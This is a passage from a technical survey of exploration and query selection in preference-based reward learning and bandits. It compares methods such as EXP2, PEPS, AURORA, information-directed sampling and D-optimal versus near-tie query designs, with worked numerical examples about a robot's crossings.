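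One option is to begin with a design and switch to random draws later. This ensures that the learner has measured every direction before it starts to trust its estimate, which helps prevent narrow draws from settling on the wrong policy. It also suits organisations that find it hard to change policies frequently. In *Design of Experiments for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, Zanette, Dong and colleagues point out that algorithms that react to each new observation can take a lot of engineering to deploy, particularly when data is collected in many places. They instead use a sample of past contexts to design a single exploration policy in advance.

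For the four crossings, a warm-up of 20 queries, split equally between Ideal–C and A–B as the optimal unweighted design requires, would reduce the standard deviation of the clearance weight from 1 to 0.15 when β = 1. If the estimate was then right, the robot would choose Ideal almost every time. But the warm-up would incur 35 units of regret. The randomised learner from the previous section, with 5 and 1 on the diagonal of V, incurs about 0.2 units per round. At that rate it would take about 175 rounds to incur as much regret as the warm-up, and the rate falls as it learns.

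A long warm-up therefore makes sense mainly when poor trajectories do little harm. In a sequential task, it also has the problem that the learner cannot obtain the trajectories it wants on demand. RPO with α = 0 could replace the design there, since it needs only an ordinary RL oracle.

### A fixed share of exploration

A learner can reserve a small share of every round for exploration instead of doing it all at the start. *Towards Minimax Policies for Online Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Kakade, 2012) analyses this approach for a harder kind of bandit, in which an adversary may change the losses in every round. The learner observes only the loss of the action it took, a number between −1 and 1.

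Their algorithm, EXP2, gives each of N actions a weight that falls exponentially with the action's estimated losses. It draws the next action from the distribution

p = (1 − γ)q + γμ,

where q is proportional to the weights and μ is a fixed exploration distribution. To estimate the loss of every action from one observation, EXP2 multiplies by the inverse of the matrix P, the average of a aᵀ under p. If p hardly ever covers some direction, P is nearly singular and the estimates become enormous. The share γ prevents this.

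The best choice of μ comes from the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the actions. By a theorem of Fritz John, μ can weight some of the points where this ellipsoid touches the action set so that, after rescaling, the weighted average of a aᵀ is the identity divided by d. Every eigenvalue of P is then at least γ/d. This construction is another form of D-optimal design, and μ is exactly the D-optimal design for any set that contains −x whenever it contains x, as the set of all feature differences does.

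For n rounds, the regret of EXP2 is at most

2γn + (log N)/η + ηnd,

where η controls how fast the weights change. The first term is the cost of exploring. Setting γ = ηd and choosing the best η gives a bound of 2√(3nd log N), and exploration accounts for a third of it. With 100 actions, ten features and 10,000 rounds, γ is about 4%, so the learner spends roughly 400 rounds on the design. Earlier versions of the algorithm had bounds that were larger by a factor of √d. As *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) recounts, one of them had explored uniformly over a barycentric spanner, a set of d actions from which one can build all the others with coefficients between −1 and 1.

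So the choice of exploration distribution can matter even if the learner uses it in only one round out of 25. But the result is hard to apply to policies. Bubeck and colleagues note that computing a close approximation to the ellipsoid takes polynomial time if the actions are given as a list of points, but is NP-hard in general if the set is an intersection of half-spaces. The visitation distributions of all policies form such an intersection. A looser ellipsoid, with d^(3/2) in place of d, is still possible but increases regret somewhat.

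### Random draws that decide what to test

In all of these methods, a random draw directly determines what the learner does next. In *Optimal Exploration is no harder than Thompson Sampling* (Li, Jamieson and Jain, 2023), the learner instead draws a reward function under which its current choice of best option would be wrong, then looks for a measurement that could rule that function out.

The setting is pure exploration in a linear bandit. Measuring x returns x · θ* plus Gaussian noise, and the learner wants to identify the best option. If it gives a share λ_x of its measurements to each x, its information against an alternative θ grows at the rate

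½ Σ λ_x (x · (θ − θ*))².

The alternatives that matter are those under which a different option is best. An optimal design chooses the shares that maximise the rate for the alternative that is hardest to rule out. The learner cannot compute this design directly because θ* is unknown. Existing methods replace θ* with an estimate and solve a separate geometric problem for every option, which is impractical for a shop with millions of products.

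The algorithm of Li and colleagues, PEPS, needs only random draws and an oracle that returns the best option for given weights. In each round, it finds the best option under its estimate θ̂ and then draws weights θ̃ from a Gaussian around θ̂, redrawing until a different option comes out on top. Next, it takes a measurement according to its current shares, mixed with a G-optimal design. The share of the G-optimal design falls over time, in proportion to t^(−1/4). Finally, it multiplies the share of each possible measurement x by

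exp(η(x · (θ̃ − θ̂))²)

and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. Measurements on which the two sets of weights disagree thus become more common.

The advantage shows in a standard test problem with three options, whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.995, 0.0998). The true weights are (1, 0), so the first option is best with a reward of 1, and the third is close behind with 0.995. These two differ almost entirely in the second feature, so measuring the second option is most useful, even though its reward is 0. The optimal design allocates about 95% of its measurements to that option, whereas Thompson sampling mostly measures the first because it looks best. In PEPS, a typical draw that favours the third option is (1, 0.06). The rewards it predicts differ from the true ones by 0.06 for the second option, 0.006 for the third and 0 for the first, so PEPS moves its measurements to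 the second option.

The table shows how many measurements each method needed to reach a given probability of identifying the best option, over 500 runs. LinGame is an existing method that solves the separate geometric problems.

| Problem | Probability | PEPS | LinGame | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | 90% | 1,027 | 828 | over 5,000 |
| Three options | 99% | 3,326 | 2,688 | over 5,000 |
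| 20 random options, six features | 90% | 294 | 186 | 431 |
| 20 random options, six features | 99% | 794 | 638 | over 1,000 |
| Best three of 12 values | 90% | 14,188 | 29,963 | not applicable |
| Best three of 12 values | 95% | 22,518 | over 30,000 | not applicable |

Thompson sampling doesn't apply to the last problem because the learner measures single values but has to choose a set of three. In these experiments, Li and colleagues left out the G-optimal share, which they suspect is needed only for their proof. They proved that the probability of a wrong answer eventually falls exponentially, at the best rate any fixed set of shares could achieve. The proof doesn't establish how soon this happens or give the learner a rule for when to stop.

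Redrawing takes longer as the learner becomes more certain, because fewer draws favour a different option. Li and colleagues argue that this is harmless in practice, because a long run of agreeing draws means the learner has almost certainly found the answer.

In preference learning, the RL oracle can serve as the oracle in PEPS, so PEPS can handle a huge number of policies. The difficulty is that PEPS keeps a separate share for each possible measurement, and here the measurements would be comparisons between trajectories. A learner could build a list of trajectory pairs as LRPO-OD does, then query the pairs on which reward functions with different best policies disagree most, instead of those that raise the determinant most. The theory would need extending, because Li and colleagues assume numerical rewards with Gaussian noise and leave logistic models to future research.

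## How do regret, information and the number of queries trade off?

The user of LRPO-OD cannot set the number of queries in advance, because it depends on how many similar trajectories the learner produces. Wu and Sun's algorithm gives the user more control, because it queries a pair of trajectories only when its uncertainty about how they compare exceeds a threshold the user sets.

### Asking only when random draws disagree

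In each round, the learner runs its latest policy and the previous one, as RPO does. It then draws two reward parameters, θ̃ and θ̃′, independently from a Gaussian distribution around its estimate, and calculates how much they disagree about the pair:

|x · θ̃ − x · θ̃′|.

If the average disagreement over many draws exceeds a threshold ε, the learner asks a person to compare the trajectories. Otherwise it moves on without updating its estimate or V.

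When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner doesn't need random draws, because the average disagreement is about 1.13 s√(xᵀV⁻¹x), where s is the width of the Gaussian. The rule is therefore a threshold on the same uncertainty measure that D-optimal design uses. The draws matter more in Wu and Sun's second algorithm, which allows other forms of reward function, because these usually have no such formula. Older active-learning methods keep track of every function that is still plausible, which is much harder to compute than a sample of them.

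Suppose V has 5 and 1 on its diagonal, s is 1, and the robot's last two crossings are always Ideal and A, which differ by one unit of clearance. With a threshold of ε = 0.5, the robot asks about them five times and then stops. Halving the threshold to 0.25 quadruples the number of queries to 20.

The learner queries only pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed level, so each query raises log det V by at least an amount proportional to ε². Since log det V grows only logarithmically with the number of queries, the learner can make at most about ds²/ε² of them. With Wu and Sun's choice of s, this bound is of order d²(κ + B²)/ε², where B is the largest possible length of θ*. Their theorem gives a looser bound, d⁴(κ + B²)²/ε².

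The price of not asking is that the learner may be wrong about the pair and repeat its mistake in every later round. The threshold limits this loss to about ε√d per round, or εT√d in total. The theorem adds a term of order √T, which remains even if the learner asks in every round. Wu and Sun set ε = T^(−β), where β is now an exponent between 0 and ½ and not the radius of the ellipsoid. Regret is then of order T^(1−β), with T^(2β) queries. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the options look like this:

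| β | ε | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3/8 | 0.03 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

The average regret per round is about ε and the number of queries is about 1/ε², so reducing the average regret tenfold takes a hundred times as many queries. The number of queries hardly depends on the number of rounds. A learner with ε = 0.1 needs about 100 queries whether it runs for 10,000 rounds or a million, although its total regret is a hundred times larger over a million rounds.

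The table is only a guide to how the quantities scale, because the actual constants are very large. With ten features and trajectories of ten steps, the regret bound includes a term of more than 10¹⁴ that doesn't depend on T.

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proved that no method can improve on these exponents. Any learner that guarantees regret of order T^(1−β) on every problem must make at least on the order of T^(2β) queries on some problem.

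Suppose two options have rewards that differ by 0.1, and the better one wins 55% of comparisons. After 100 answers, the standard error of the win rate is still five percentage points, so a learner with far fewer answers can barely tell which option is better. If it picks the wrong one for 10,000 rounds, its total regret is 1,000. To guarantee much less regret than this, a learner therefore needs at least on the order of 100 answers.

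The proof starts with ordinary bandits in which the learner decides whether to look at each reward. A method for comparisons would also solve this problem, because the learner could try both options, look at the two rewards and declare the higher one the winner, tossing a coin if they are equal. The limit for ordinary bandits therefore applies to comparisons too, and to Wu and Sun's problem, which includes comparisons as a special case. But the upper and lower bounds match only in how they grow with T. For two actions, a million rounds and β = ½, the constants in the proof guarantee only that the learner needs at least about 60 queries.

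### Fewer queries when one option is clearly best

A problem is hardest for the learner when the gap between the best and second-best options is too small to detect easily but large enough to matter. If the gap is wider, the learner can eventually stop making queries.

Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, AURORA, is for contextual dueling bandits. In each round of this problem, the learner receives a new context, such as a prompt, and picks two actions. AURORA keeps every preference function that fits the answers so far and lists each action that is best under at least one of them. If the list contains only one action, AURORA takes it without requesting a comparison. Otherwise it picks two actions from the list, possibly the same one twice, and requests a comparison.

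Suppose the best action beats every other by at least Δ in every context. If the learner could predict all the differences with an error smaller than Δ, every remaining function would have the same best action, so the learner asks only when its uncertainty about some pair is at least Δ. For linear rewards, a determinant argument like the one above limits this to about d²/Δ² times. One factor of d comes from the number of directions to measure and the other from the squared radius of the confidence ellipsoid, which is proportional to d. With ten features and a gap of 0.1, the limit is about 10,000 queries, which avoids none of the queries in the first 10,000 rounds but 99% of them over a million rounds.

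Sekhari and colleagues also summarise their general theorem as d²/Δ², where d is the eluder dimension. This measures the complexity of a function class, and for linear functions it is roughly the number of features. The full bound contains the cube of the number of actions and other factors that can grow with d. However, their proof gives a smaller bound for long runs, which is again of order d²/Δ² when rewards are linear and the number of actions is fixed. Their lower bound for A actions is A/Δ², so they have not shown that the d² is necessary, and they suspect it isn't.

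This rule and Wu and Sun's waste queries in different ways. Suppose the robot's V has 5 and 2 on its diagonal, its estimate is (1, 1), and the width of its draws and the radius of its ellipsoid are both 1. If its last two crossings were Ideal and C, the amount by which Ideal is better than C would differ by 1.9 on average between two draws. Wu and Sun's learner would therefore ask for any ε below 1.9, even though Ideal is better in 99% of the draws. AURORA's learner wouldn't ask, because Ideal is the best crossing under every set of weights in the ellipsoid.

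But AURORA's learner asks about near-ties even when the answer would barely affect the reward. If many prompts have two equally good answers, it may have to query a person every time one of those prompts comes up. Sekhari and colleagues have a version of their theorem for this case, in which the bound on queries grows with the number of rounds that have a small gap. An obvious combination is to ask only when the draws disagree about which option is best and the difference in reward could be larger than ε.

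AURORA also controls how much regret its queries cause. At first, the learner chooses both actions uniformly at random from the list. Once its estimated regret reaches a limit of order √T, it favours actions that look good. With four actions and a parameter γ of 100, it picks an action that looks 0.1 worse than the best with probability 1/(4 + 100 × 0.1), or about 7%, and one that looks 0.5 worse with probability about 2%.

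For sequential tasks, Sekhari and colleagues run one copy of AURORA for each step of the trajectory, which multiplies the query bound by the number of steps. An expert compares two actions in the same state by how well the expert would do after each. This is probably easier than imagining perfect behaviour, which Zhan and colleagues' version requires. The learner can outperform the expert, because choosing the best action at each step can improve on what the expert would have done.

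### The useful option that nobody wants

The regret discussed so far comes from making too few queries. A learner that makes many queries can still learn slowly if it only tries options that might be best.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, demonstrate this with three options in an ordinary linear bandit, where the learner sees rewards with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The problem on which Thompson sampling did so badly against PEPS is of the same kind. Suppose people care only about speed, so θ* = (1, 0), and the robot can make these crossings:

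| Crossing | Speed | Clearance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Slow | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The robot chooses Fast in most rounds, so it soon has a very accurate estimate of the weight on speed without adding regret. Mixed would be better than Fast if the weight on clearance were above 0.5, and the robot has to measure that weight to rule this out.

Slow measures the weight on clearance directly. Mixed measures it only through a coefficient of 0.02, so 2,500 runs of Mixed provide as much information about the weight as one run of Slow. Each run of Mixed adds 0.01 to the regret, so those 2,500 runs add 25, while one run of Slow adds 1. The best strategy is therefore to run Slow, the worst crossing, to learn about Mixed, the second best. In Lattimore and Szepesvári's analysis, a learner that runs for n rounds needs about 8 log n runs of Slow, or 110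 in a million rounds. Without Slow, the necessary regret would rise from 110 to about 2,800.

An optimistic learner stops choosing Slow too early. It tries Slow only while the weight on clearance could be above 1, since only then could Slow be the best crossing. Showing that the weight is below 1 takes a quarter as many measurements as showing that it is below 0.5. Even with the narrowest confidence intervals the theory allows, the learner would run Slow about 28 times and then need about 207,000 runs of Mixed to get the remaining information. Its regret would be about 2,100, or 19 times the minimum. If Mixed were closer to Fast, with features (0.999, 0.002), the ratio would be larger still in a long enough run, and it has no upper limit.

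Thompson sampling has the same problem. A draw favours Slow only if its weight on clearance exceeds its weight on speed, and such draws become very rare long before the learner has ruled out Mixed. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove their result in full for optimism but only sketch the argument for Thompson sampling.

The advantage appears only in long runs. In 10,000 rounds, a robot that always chose Mixed would lose 100, while the best strategy for ruling out Mixed would already lose 74. This is why both methods can be close to optimal in the worst case and far from optimal on a particular problem as the number of rounds grows. The asymptotically optimal algorithm that Lattimore and Szepesvári propose, which they call "extraordinarily naive", is hardly practical either. In a million rounds, it would try each of two crossings four times, estimate all the rewards from those eight trials and use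 the estimates to plan the remaining rounds.

### What changes when people compare

*Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015) describes comparisons in which the learner earns the average reward of the two options but sees only which one won. Comparing Fast with itself therefore gives the robot no information, so it can no longer learn the weight on speed without incurring regret.

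Slow is useless if people only compare these three crossings. The robot could estimate the difference between Fast and Mixed by having people compare each with Slow, then subtracting one estimated difference from the other, but this would be noisier than a direct comparison and cause much more regret.

However, a pair of bad options can still be useful. Suppose the robot can also make two crossings in which it spills what is on its tray, and it already knows that a spill lowers the reward by 5 units. One crossing has speed 1 and no clearance, and the other has clearance 2 and no speed. Their rewards are −4 and −5. The spill penalties cancel when the two are compared, which leaves a feature difference of (1, −2). This is exactly 100 times the difference between Fast and Mixed, so learning which spilling crossing is better also reveals which of Fast and Mixed is better.

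| Pair | Queries needed | Regret per query | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Mixed | 160,000 | 0.005 | 800 |
| The two spills | 20 | 5.5 | 110 |

Here, "needed" means enough queries to make the standard error half the reward difference. The bad pair needs 1/8,000 as many answers and also leads to less regret. With α = 1, RPO would never show this pair once the robot was sure how bad a spill is, because neither crossing would be the best under any likely draw. A D-optimal design might well choose it.

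This example exaggerates the benefit, since few people would collect even 20 answers to gain 0.01 in reward. It also assumes that people judge speed and clearance the same way whether or not there was a spill. Real annotators might consider only the spill.

### Good results during learning or at the end

A learner that avoids bad options during learning may also make a worse final choice. The theorem by Bubeck and colleagues makes this precise for ordinary bandits with at least three options that either succeed or fail. Suppose a method guarantees regret of at most a constant times r(n) after n rounds on every such problem. Then, for any set of success rates that are all different and all below 1, there is some order of the options for which its expected final gap is at least

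(Δ/2) e^(−D r(n)),

where Δ is the difference between the two best options and D is a constant that depends on the problem.

The proof considers an unlucky case in which the best option succeeds half of the time but fails in all of its early trials. The best achievable regret on a fixed problem grows like log n, and a learner with regret that low cannot keep trying options that look this bad. If it tries such an option about log n times, it makes 7 trials in a thousand rounds and 14 in a million, and the probability that they all fail falls only from 1 in 128 to 1 in 16,000. A learner that divided a thousand rounds equally among three options would try each one 333 times, and the probability that the best one failed every time would be negligible. The final gap therefore shrinks exponentially with equal sampling, but only like a power of n for a method with logarithmic regret.

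Equal sampling is not always better for the final choice. With 20 options, 19 of which are 0.1 worse than the best, Bubeck and colleagues' bound for equal sampling is 1.9 e^(−n/2,000). No choice can lose more than 0.1, and the bound stays above that until about 6,000 rounds have passed, so it isn't useful before then. They found that optimistic methods can leave a smaller gap when n is small or moderate, because they spend fewer rounds on clearly bad options. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* describes a compromise, Successive Rejects, which samples the remaining options equally and discards the worst at the end of each phase. Its gap also shrinks exponentially.

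Low regret also guarantees a reasonable final choice. If the learner picks one of its past choices at random, that choice's expected gap equals the average regret per round, so regret of order √T gives a gap of order 1/√T. The worst-case bounds for RPO's two variants therefore show no advantage for pure exploration, because a policy drawn at random from the low-regret variant's history has a gap of the same order. Any advantage has to come from problems where the best policy is clearly better than the rest.

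### Paying for information

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give the learner an explicit rule for when information is worth the regret. In each round, it chooses its action at random from the distribution with the smallest value of

(expected regret)² / (information gain).

The information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy, about which action is best. Information that cannot change the choice of action adds nothing to it. Russo and Van Roy illustrate this with a shop that can show a customer any number of products. Showing all of them is always best, because the customer can then pick a favourite. A learner that also valued information about the customer's other tastes might hide the favourite to learn the second choice.

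Suppose exactly one of 16 actions has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. A 17th action has reward 1/(2k) if the kth action is the one with reward 1, so trying it reveals which action is best.

| First action | Expected regret | Information (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 16 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 2.6 |
| The revealing action | 0.89 | 4 | 0.2 |

The learner picks the revealing action, which shows which action is best, so its total regret is about 0.9. A Thompson sampler never tries the revealing action, because that action's reward is never more than ½ and so cannot be the highest. The sampler tries the other actions one at a time and fails 7.5 times on average before it finds the best one.

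If the ratio of squared regret to information gain is at most Ψ in every round, the regret of a round is at most the square root of the product of Ψ and that round's information gain. The information gains cannot add up to more than the initial entropy H, so the total expected regret after T rounds is at most √(ΨHT). Information-directed sampling minimises the ratio, so every bound of this kind for Thompson sampling also applies to it. However, it looks only one observation ahead, so it isn't guaranteed to do better than Thompson sampling on every problem. *The End of Optimism?* mentions information-theoretic methods as a promising direction, and *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020) later developed a version based on the earlier paper's lower bound.

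*Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* (2021) adapts the method to comparisons. With probability p, the learner compares its current favourite with another option x. Otherwise it shows the favourite twice, which gives no feedback. It chooses x and p together to minimise

(δ + pD)² / (pI),

where δ is an estimate of how much worse the favourite could be than the true best option, D is how much worse x looks than the favourite, and I is the information from comparing the two. If D is larger than δ, the best p is δ/D, and substituting this gives 4δD/I. The learner therefore picks the option with the smallest D/I, the loss per unit of information, and asks less often as δ shrinks.

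Suppose the robot's V has 5 and 1 on its diagonal, its estimate is (1, 1), and Ideal is its favourite. If it measures information by the increase in log det V, its choices are as follows:

| Compare Ideal with | Estimated loss D | Information I | D/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| B | 2 | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| C | 4 | 1.76 | 2.3 |

A D-optimal learner would compare Ideal with C, but this learner compares it with A. If Ideal might be worse than the true best crossing by δ = 0.1, the learner makes a query in one round out of ten. Once δ falls to 0.01, it makes a query in one round out of a hundred. The same rule therefore balances regret against both information and the number of queries. However, the learner cannot compare the two spilling crossings with each other, because every comparison includes the favourite. It also has to evaluate every option in every round, which is impossible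 when the options are all the policies for a large task.

### Filtering the random draws

A learner can avoid searching all the options by drawing several at random and picking the most useful. Kobiela and Gutmann (2026) tested this idea in *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design*. Their learner designs simulated biological experiments and observes numerical results or molecule counts rather than preferences.

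Before any experiment, Kobiela and Gutmann train one network to find a good design for any given set of biological parameters, and others to estimate which parameters and designs are plausible given the results so far. The learner can then produce Thompson samples almost instantly. It draws a set of candidate designs and runs the one that scores best on a criterion such as low expected regret, high information gain about the best design, or a low ratio of squared regret to information.

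In the first test, the learner chose how strongly to activate a foreign gene in bacteria to produce as much fluorescent protein as possible. Too much activation overloads the cell. For each criterion, the learner ran three experiments selected by that criterion, then chose a fourth design to minimise expected regret. The figures below are averages over 1,000 simulated runs, and the cumulative regret includes the fourth design.

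| How the learner chose | Final regret | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 0.057 | 6.11 |
| Thompson sampling, unfiltered | 0.027 | 1.31 |
| Filtered by expected regret | 0.105 | 0.96 |
| Filtered by information gain | 0.013 | 3.12 |
| Filtered by the ratio | 0.012 | 0.88 |
| Information gain, all designs | 0.009 | 6.62 |
| The ratio, all designs | 0.013 | 0.89 |

Filtering by information gain halved the final regret of Thompson sampling but more than doubled its cumulative regret. Filtering by the ratio lowered both. Always choosing the design with the lowest expected regret gave the highest final regret, higher even than random experiments, because the learner often chose designs close to ones it had already tried. Searching all designs for the most informative one reduced final regret a little further, but caused as much cumulative regret as random experiments.

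The second test was a genetic oscillator with three quantities to choose and very noisy results. The learner searched all designs instead of filtering draws, and Kobiela and Gutmann averaged over 100 sets of true parameters. The ratio again had lower cumulative regret (0.83) than Thompson sampling (1.11), while information gain had 2.05. Final regret was 0.051 for information gain, 0.078 for Thompson sampling and 0.090 for the ratio, with standard errors of about 0.02, so the differences were too small to be reliable.

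These results support filtering random draws when a learner can run only a few experiments and its simulator is realistic. Preference learning would be harder because a yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, so three queries would reveal much less than three measurements of protein. Each candidate would also be a policy, so the learner would have to do a full round of reinforcement learning for every draw unless it could train a single network to produce good policies for many reward functions. With such a network, it could reject uninformative policies before running them. LRPO-OD filters only after running both policies, so its filtering reduces the number of queries but does not avoid the regret from running those policies.

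## Is D-optimality the right measure of an informative comparison?

LRPO-OD chooses which stored pairs to show people by how much each would raise the determinant of V. This treats every direction of θ as equally worth measuring, including directions that affect no decision. For example, once it is clear that both weights are positive, it is also clear that Ideal is the best of the four crossings. A D-optimal learner would still keep making queries, because they would raise the determinant.

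*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) objects to all methods that seek information about the reward parameters. Many different parameters lead to the same behaviour, so queries that tell them apart can be wasted. These methods also put as much effort into learning a weight that matters for only a few trajectories as one that matters for all of them.

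### The case for the determinant

*cvxoptdes* (2026), which describes software for designing experiments, states that in linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the expected information gain about θ is half the increase in log det V. The most informative set of queries is therefore exactly the D-optimal one, and doubling the determinant yields half a bit of expected information. For yes-or-no answers, the formula holds only approximately, with H in place of V, but the approximation improves as the data accumulate and the uncertainty about θ becomes close to Gaussian.

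The best design under D-optimality also does not depend on the units of the features. Transforming the features by an invertible matrix M changes the design matrix V to MVMᵀ (leaving the λ term aside), which has determinant (det M)² det V. Every design's determinant changes by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. A-optimality lacks this property. If a programmer starts recording clearance in centimetres instead of metres, the weight on clearance becomes a hundred times smaller and its variance 10,000 times smaller, so an A-optimal learner would almost stop measuring it. *FLEX* (2023), which uses D-optimality to explore physical systems, cites this invariance as an advantage, along with the simple formula for updating the determinant after each observation. But the invariance also explains the objection above, because a criterion that gives the same result under any rescaling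 cannot favour the directions that matter most.

Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality for two practical reasons. The first is that A-optimality requires the inverse of the information matrix, but this is a minor objection because greedy D-optimal selection usually computes that inverse anyway. The second, more important reason is that G-optimality requires a list of the predictions that matter. A company that collects comparisons today may use them next year to train a different model for different users, and it cannot list those predictions now. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also argues that D-optimality suits learners that need to estimate the whole reward parameter, because it spreads information over all directions. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem offers some further reassurance, since an unweighted D-optimal design also minimises the worst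 uncertainty over the candidate pairs.

So D-optimality is a sensible default for a learner that has no information about how people will answer or what the reward function will be used for, but most learners have some information about at least one of these.

### Near-ties as targets

Suppose a learner must predict which option people prefer in every candidate pair. It estimates a reward difference of 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.8 for another. The first interval is wider, but it runs from 1 to 5, so the preferred option is already clear. The second runs from −0.6 to 1, so either option could be preferred. A design that chooses pairs by interval width alone would still query the first pair.

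Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun build on this observation in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. The error in a predicted reward difference is at most a constant times √(xᵀH⁻¹x), and the prediction has the right sign if this error is smaller than the true difference |θ* · x|. Their design therefore chooses the proportions of queries that minimise the largest value of

√(xᵀH⁻¹x) / |θ* · x|

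over all candidate pairs. Here H is the Fisher information per query under those proportions. A G-optimal design would minimise the numerator alone. Dividing by the reward difference shifts queries towards whatever helps to settle near-ties.

For the four crossings with θ* = (1, 1), a D-optimal design based on Fisher information divides its queries equally between the pairs A–B and B–C. The hardest preferences to determine are A over B and Ideal over A, because the rewards in each pair differ by only 1. Zhao and Jun's design makes these two preferences equally certain by giving 68% of queries to A–B and 32% to B–C. The D-optimal design would need about 36% more queries to predict all six preferences with the same confidence.

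The learner does not know θ*, so the algorithm works in rounds. It gets a first estimate from a G-optimal warm-up. In each round it computes a new design for the unsettled pairs, collects answers, drops the pairs whose estimated difference is now large enough, and halves the difference it tries to detect. Finally, it repeats all the queries from the rounds and fits θ to the new answers, because its confidence bound holds only if the answers did not influence the choice of pairs. This roughly doubles the number of labels.

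The leading term in the number of labels is proportional to the square of the minimised ratio. The other terms, including the warm-up, do not depend on how close the near-ties are. Zhao and Jun prove that no method that is reliable on every problem can improve on the leading term by more than logarithms and a constant that depends on the largest reward difference. The other terms are not negligible, since with ten features and 95% confidence the theoretical warm-up alone takes more than a million labels.

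A second, greedy algorithm is much simpler. It queries the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the interval) − |θ̂ · x|.

The two pairs above score −1 and 0.6, so the learner picks the near-tie. The score is positive only while the interval includes zero.

An example from Zhao and Jun shows how many queries this can save. Each of d pairs measures a different feature, and the reward difference is 1 in every pair but the last, where it is a small ε. Settling a difference of size m takes about 1/m² queries. A rule that always queries the widest interval divides its queries almost equally, so it has to query every pair about 1/ε² times, for a total of about d/ε². Selection by the greedy score stops querying a pair once it is settled, so it needs only about d + 1/ε². With ten pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 queries against 110, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem is about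 a G-optimal rule, but D-optimal selection would do no better here, because it also divides its queries equally.

The benefit of the extra labels is less impressive. If a D-optimal learner stopped after 110 queries, it would have 11 answers about each pair. By the same rough count, this is more than enough for the nine clear preferences, so it would be unsure only about the last pair, where a wrong choice loses 0.1. The score leads the learner to use most of its queries where mistakes matter least. An exact tie would be worse, since the greedy learner would use all its remaining queries on it. The theory excludes this case by assumption.

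Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should do more than identify the best answer. A model that ranks the best of three answers first has no suboptimality gap, even if it puts the other two in the wrong order. This is a good reason to care about more than the best answer, but it doesn't mean that every misordered pair matters equally. Targeting near-ties also assumes that people can reliably tell which of two similarly good answers is better.

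### Why closeness alone is not enough

Uncertainty sampling scores pairs by p(1 − p) alone, so only their closeness to a tie matters. It would give the highest possible score to comparing a crossing with itself. Volume removal, an older method that picks the question expected to rule out the most remaining reward functions, has the same flaw. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) notes that comparing a trajectory with itself can be the best possible query under volume removal unless people may answer "about equal".

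In a synthetic experiment by Zhao and Jun, uncertainty sampling did much worse than any other method. The experiment used 100 pairs with 15 features. The 60 easy pairs had feature differences of length 1 and rewards that differed by at least 0.61. The 40 hard pairs had feature differences of length 0.15 and rewards that differed by less than 0.1. The hard pairs' feature differences all lay in one plane, so queries about them gave no information about the other 13 directions. These differences were also so short that each hard pair gave only about a fortieth as much information as an easy pair. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs and left the intervals for many easy pairs wide.

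A practical version of the round-based algorithm, with 75 warm-up labels instead of the theoretical number and no repetition at the end, did best after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. The measure of success was the share of pairs whose estimated reward difference exceeded its estimated uncertainty. This is what the algorithm is designed to achieve, so the test favours it. A learner could also predict many of the remaining pairs correctly without being certain.

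The greedy score led throughout the earlier experiment on Anthropic's dataset, in which D-optimal selection stalled and uncertainty sampling caught up. The score's formula suggests why it did well at every stage. Early on, the intervals are wide and the estimates poor, so differences in width dominate the score, as they do in D-optimal selection. Later, the estimated reward differences matter more.

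Zhao and Jun's formula for the D-optimal design weights each query by its estimated Fisher information, so the design may have used the labels, although their explanation of the stall implies that it ignored them. If it did ignore them, the result is weak evidence about a D-optimal learner that uses them. APO, the algorithm of Das and colleagues, updates its interval widths after every batch, and it also did worse than the greedy score.

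They then tested whether the reward models could choose good answers. For each of 1,000 new prompts, a language model generated eight answers, the reward model picked one, and two larger reward models scored the choice. The greedy method did better than all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets, but its lead over D-optimal selection was smaller than its lead over the weakest method, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

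*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared three ways of choosing queries for neural reward models and also found that closeness is a poor criterion on its own. Information gain worked best overall, followed by disagreement between plausible models and then uncertainty sampling. Unlike uncertainty sampling, information gain beat random selection for every learning algorithm in the study.

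### Working back from the final policy

One can instead start from the loss that matters and calculate which errors in θ contribute to it. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, do this for language models. They assume the developer generates many answers to each prompt, which is cheap, and pays people to compare only some of them. The developer then trains the model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

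The goal is to maximise the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model π₀. The KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and τ sets how strongly the developer penalises changes. The best policy π* gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ),

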